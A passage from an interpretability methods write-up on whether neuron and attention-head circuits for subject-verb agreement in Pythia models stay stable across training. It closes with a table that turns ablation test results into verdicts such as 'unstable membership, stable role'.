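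Training can replace nearly all the neurons behind a behavior at once. In one Pythia-410M run, Yao and colleagues found that 12 neurons at the subject's position were enough for half of the agreement effect at step 50,000. After a spike in the training loss, none of those 12 were among the 30 neurons needed at the end. The spike hadn't hurt the model's performance on agreement.

For a fixed model, membership is the better criterion because the heads can be listed in advance and a claim of stability can be shown to be false. For comparisons across checkpoints and seeds, reporting membership and role separately makes more sense. Under this approach, the agreement mechanism in Pythia-1B has unstable membership but a mostly stable role.

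### From test results to a verdict

The rows below assume that the experimenter fixed the members, the sign and the minimum size before running the confirmation tests.

| Test pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The interval on new prompts includes zero | Unconfirmed; collect more prompts or drop it |
| The interval excludes zero, but the interaction is no larger than in control pairs | Too small to count as a coalition |
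| The interaction holds in some templates and clearly vanishes or reverses in others | Specific to those templates |
| It appears under zero ablation but not mean ablation | Probably an effect of constant outputs; check the reference texts |
| It appears in probability, loss or accuracy but not in logit difference | Probably an effect of the scale |
| It passes the tests above and keeps its sign and members when outside heads are removed | Stable in this model |
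| It does all this, but ablating it harms unrelated tasks just as much | Stable but general-purpose |
| Retention is well above 1 after one outside head is removed | Stable, with that head as a likely backup |
| Retention is near zero after one outside head is removed, and the model still works | That head may be a missing member; add it and retest |
| The sign reverses after outside heads are removed | Dependent on context; report the sign for each context |
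| Retention falls equally for the coalition and the control pairs | No verdict; the model is close to failing |
| Other heads do the same job at another checkpoint or seed | Unstable membership, stable role |
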